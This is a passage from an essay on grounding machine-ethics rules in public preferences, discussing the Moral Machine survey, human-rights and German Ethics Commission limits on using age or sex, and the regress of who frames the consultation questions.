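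Comparing preferences with ethical theories works well for removing an attribute that respondents should not have used, but less well for adding one they never saw. A utilitarian might notice that the data contain nothing about dependents, but policymakers would have no public judgments about dependents to compare with the theory. Citizens could raise the subject in their discussions, which makes those discussions more important than the phrase "where possible" suggests.

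In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. Collective reflective equilibrium needs both, because we can't determine how much weight a moral theory deserves by counting its supporters, or learn what the public thinks by checking whether theories agree.

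In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) compare the method with referendums on whether patients' responsibility for their own illness should affect their care. They argue that a referendum gives a crude result, while surveys and citizens' juries can show why people hold a view and under what conditions. That is a real advantage, but a referendum lets every voter decide, while this method leaves the decision to a small group. Savulescu also helped to invent the method, so the comparison isn't independent. The idea has spread beyond philosophy journals, and Bauer (2026) reports that a national research programme in Singapore, which covers AI among other subjects, is named after it.

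### Objections to using the data at all

The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine "useless". According to Paulo and colleagues, Harris compared it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. Harris also objected that the team ignored the law, and cited an 1884 English case in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. The court convicted them of murder although they had acted out of necessity.

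Paulo and colleagues reply that laws can change, and that a democracy may take public preferences into account when changing them, as long as it respects constitutional rights. They add that the sailors acted in an emergency, while a government regulating cars makes its decisions before accidents happen. Both points are fair. The comparison with a flat earth also assumes that moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, which philosophers dispute. Even if Harris is right about that, the comparison refutes only the view that a poll determines what is right. Harris's stronger objection is that visitors gave quick, unconsidered answers, as if playing a computer game.

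Etienne also argues that nobody would be clearly responsible for a death if a car made the decision, because cars aren't moral agents. This seems less persuasive, since a government can hold a manufacturer responsible for the rule installed in its cars. But the manufacturer shouldn't escape blame by saying that the public voted for the rule.

Human rights law provides a more precise objection. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights on grounds such as sex, race, religion, social origin, property or "other status". If a government approved cars that always killed the man or the poorer person, it would be protecting some lives less than others. A large majority in favour would not make this acceptable, because rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

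This objection is strongest for sex and social status. Article 14 doesn't name age, although "other status" may cover it. Everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule favouring the young, unlike one favouring one sex, doesn't permanently favour the same people. That doesn't prove such a rule fair, but the argument against it has to be different from the argument against favouring one sex.

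### Excluding an attribute openly

The German Ethics Commission openly excluded age. Its ninth rule prohibits any distinction between people in unavoidable accidents based on personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Savulescu and colleagues read the rule as an application of the Kantian principle that nobody's rights may be sacrificed for the good of others.

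Suppose instead that the Moral Machine team had left age out without comment. A car built on their data would ignore age, just as one that followed the German rule would. But nothing in the data would forbid an engineer from adding age to the first car later. If that car then began to treat people with walking frames differently, an elderly pedestrian could complain that this violated the German rule, but could not base the complaint on the data.

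People can also dispute an exclusion that is stated openly. Awad and colleagues did this when they contrasted the German rule with their own results and warned of a public backlash. Their evidence that the rule clashes with public opinion is weaker than it looks, because majorities of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to disregard age when given the option. Still, the disagreement is useful because both sides can see what is in dispute, which they could not if the attribute had been left out without mention.

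The Moral Machine omitted ethnicity without comment. Savulescu and colleagues point out that participants were never asked whether they would rather save members of their own ethnic group, and that policymakers should ignore such a preference however strong it is. Few people would object to leaving ethnicity out. But if the team had justified the omission by saying that nobody's chance of survival should depend on the group they were born into, readers could have asked why the team didn't exclude gender for the same reason.

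Openness doesn't make the German rule correct or democratic. A public body can explain its reasons clearly and still consult too few people. Bonnefon, of the Moral Machine team, doesn't object to trusting well-informed specialists, but he thought it unfortunate that citizens could not voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

### Who frames the first question

Letting the public choose the attributes would not fully answer Bonnefon's complaint, because someone still has to write the question that asks people to choose. Freedman and colleagues asked an open question about kidney patients, but they still had to decide whom to ask, whether to give age as an example, and how to sort the answers. They could have put those decisions to the public too, but someone would then have had to frame that consultation, and the same would be true of any further consultation.

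Baum makes a similar argument about any attempt to base a machine's ethics on society's views. Designers have to settle three things before the process starts:

- **Standing**, or whose views count. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and future generations can't answer a survey at all.
- **Measurement**, or how to find out what those people think. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to have different values depending on whether a car observes her driving or asks her how she ought to drive. The choice of attributes belongs here too.
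- **Aggregation**, or how to combine the views. Some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything, and two such people may want opposite things.

A process can later change these choices, but only by following the rules it started with. Baum calls this the problem of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote" and notes that women first gained the vote in the United States and elsewhere because men voted to give it to them. Designers who program an ethical theory directly have the same problem, since they must decide whose welfare counts. Consulting the public therefore doesn't relieve designers of ethical choices, though the argument doesn't show that they should stop doing it.

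Some starting points are still better than others, despite the regress. An open question gives respondents more freedom than a fixed list. But a designer has to end the regress somewhere, and each of the usual places to end it has a weakness.

Rights can exclude some attributes before anyone votes. They give a firm reason to leave out race even if most people would use it. But someone has to write and interpret them, and reasonable lists of rights can differ. For example, the German rule and the European Convention differ on age. Rights also settle only some of what a survey should include, and they don't determine whether a kidney survey should mention dependents.

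Deliberation lets people challenge the questions they are given as well as answer them. A citizens' jury could ask why nobody had mentioned dependents, which a visitor to a survey website can't do. But the organisers still choose the jury, the experts and the opening question. Baum also warns that groups can fall into groupthink and favour their own members, and notes that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy.

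**Public reasons** are reasons that people with different moral outlooks could accept. Requiring them would force designers to explain each exclusion in terms that others can assess. A team could say it left out race because using race would be wrong, and others could debate that, but it would be embarrassed to say it was following its sponsor's preference. However, there are respectable reasons both for and against excluding age, and a clever team could find a respectable reason for almost any list.

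If people have **the power to contest and revise** a decision, the first list doesn't have to be right. Patients could challenge a hospital's rule, and the hospital would have to review it. This may be the most practical answer to the regress, but people can't easily challenge an omission they don't know about, and the victims of a car's rule may be dead. Those who benefit from a rule may also control whether it changes, as when women depended on male voters to gain the vote. Organised groups could also exploit the process. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, about a later paper by Baum, warns that people could try to change the views that a machine collects, or even the membership of the society it collects them from.

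A hospital could combine all four. It could rule out race and religion as a matter of rights, ask patients and the public an open question about everything else, let a citizens' jury revise the list, and then publish its reasons and a date for reviewing the rule. It would still have to decide which proposals to remove, as did the organisers who asked the public for chatbot rules, and whom to invite to the jury. But a patient who disagreed would know whom to ask for the reason and when the decision could change.
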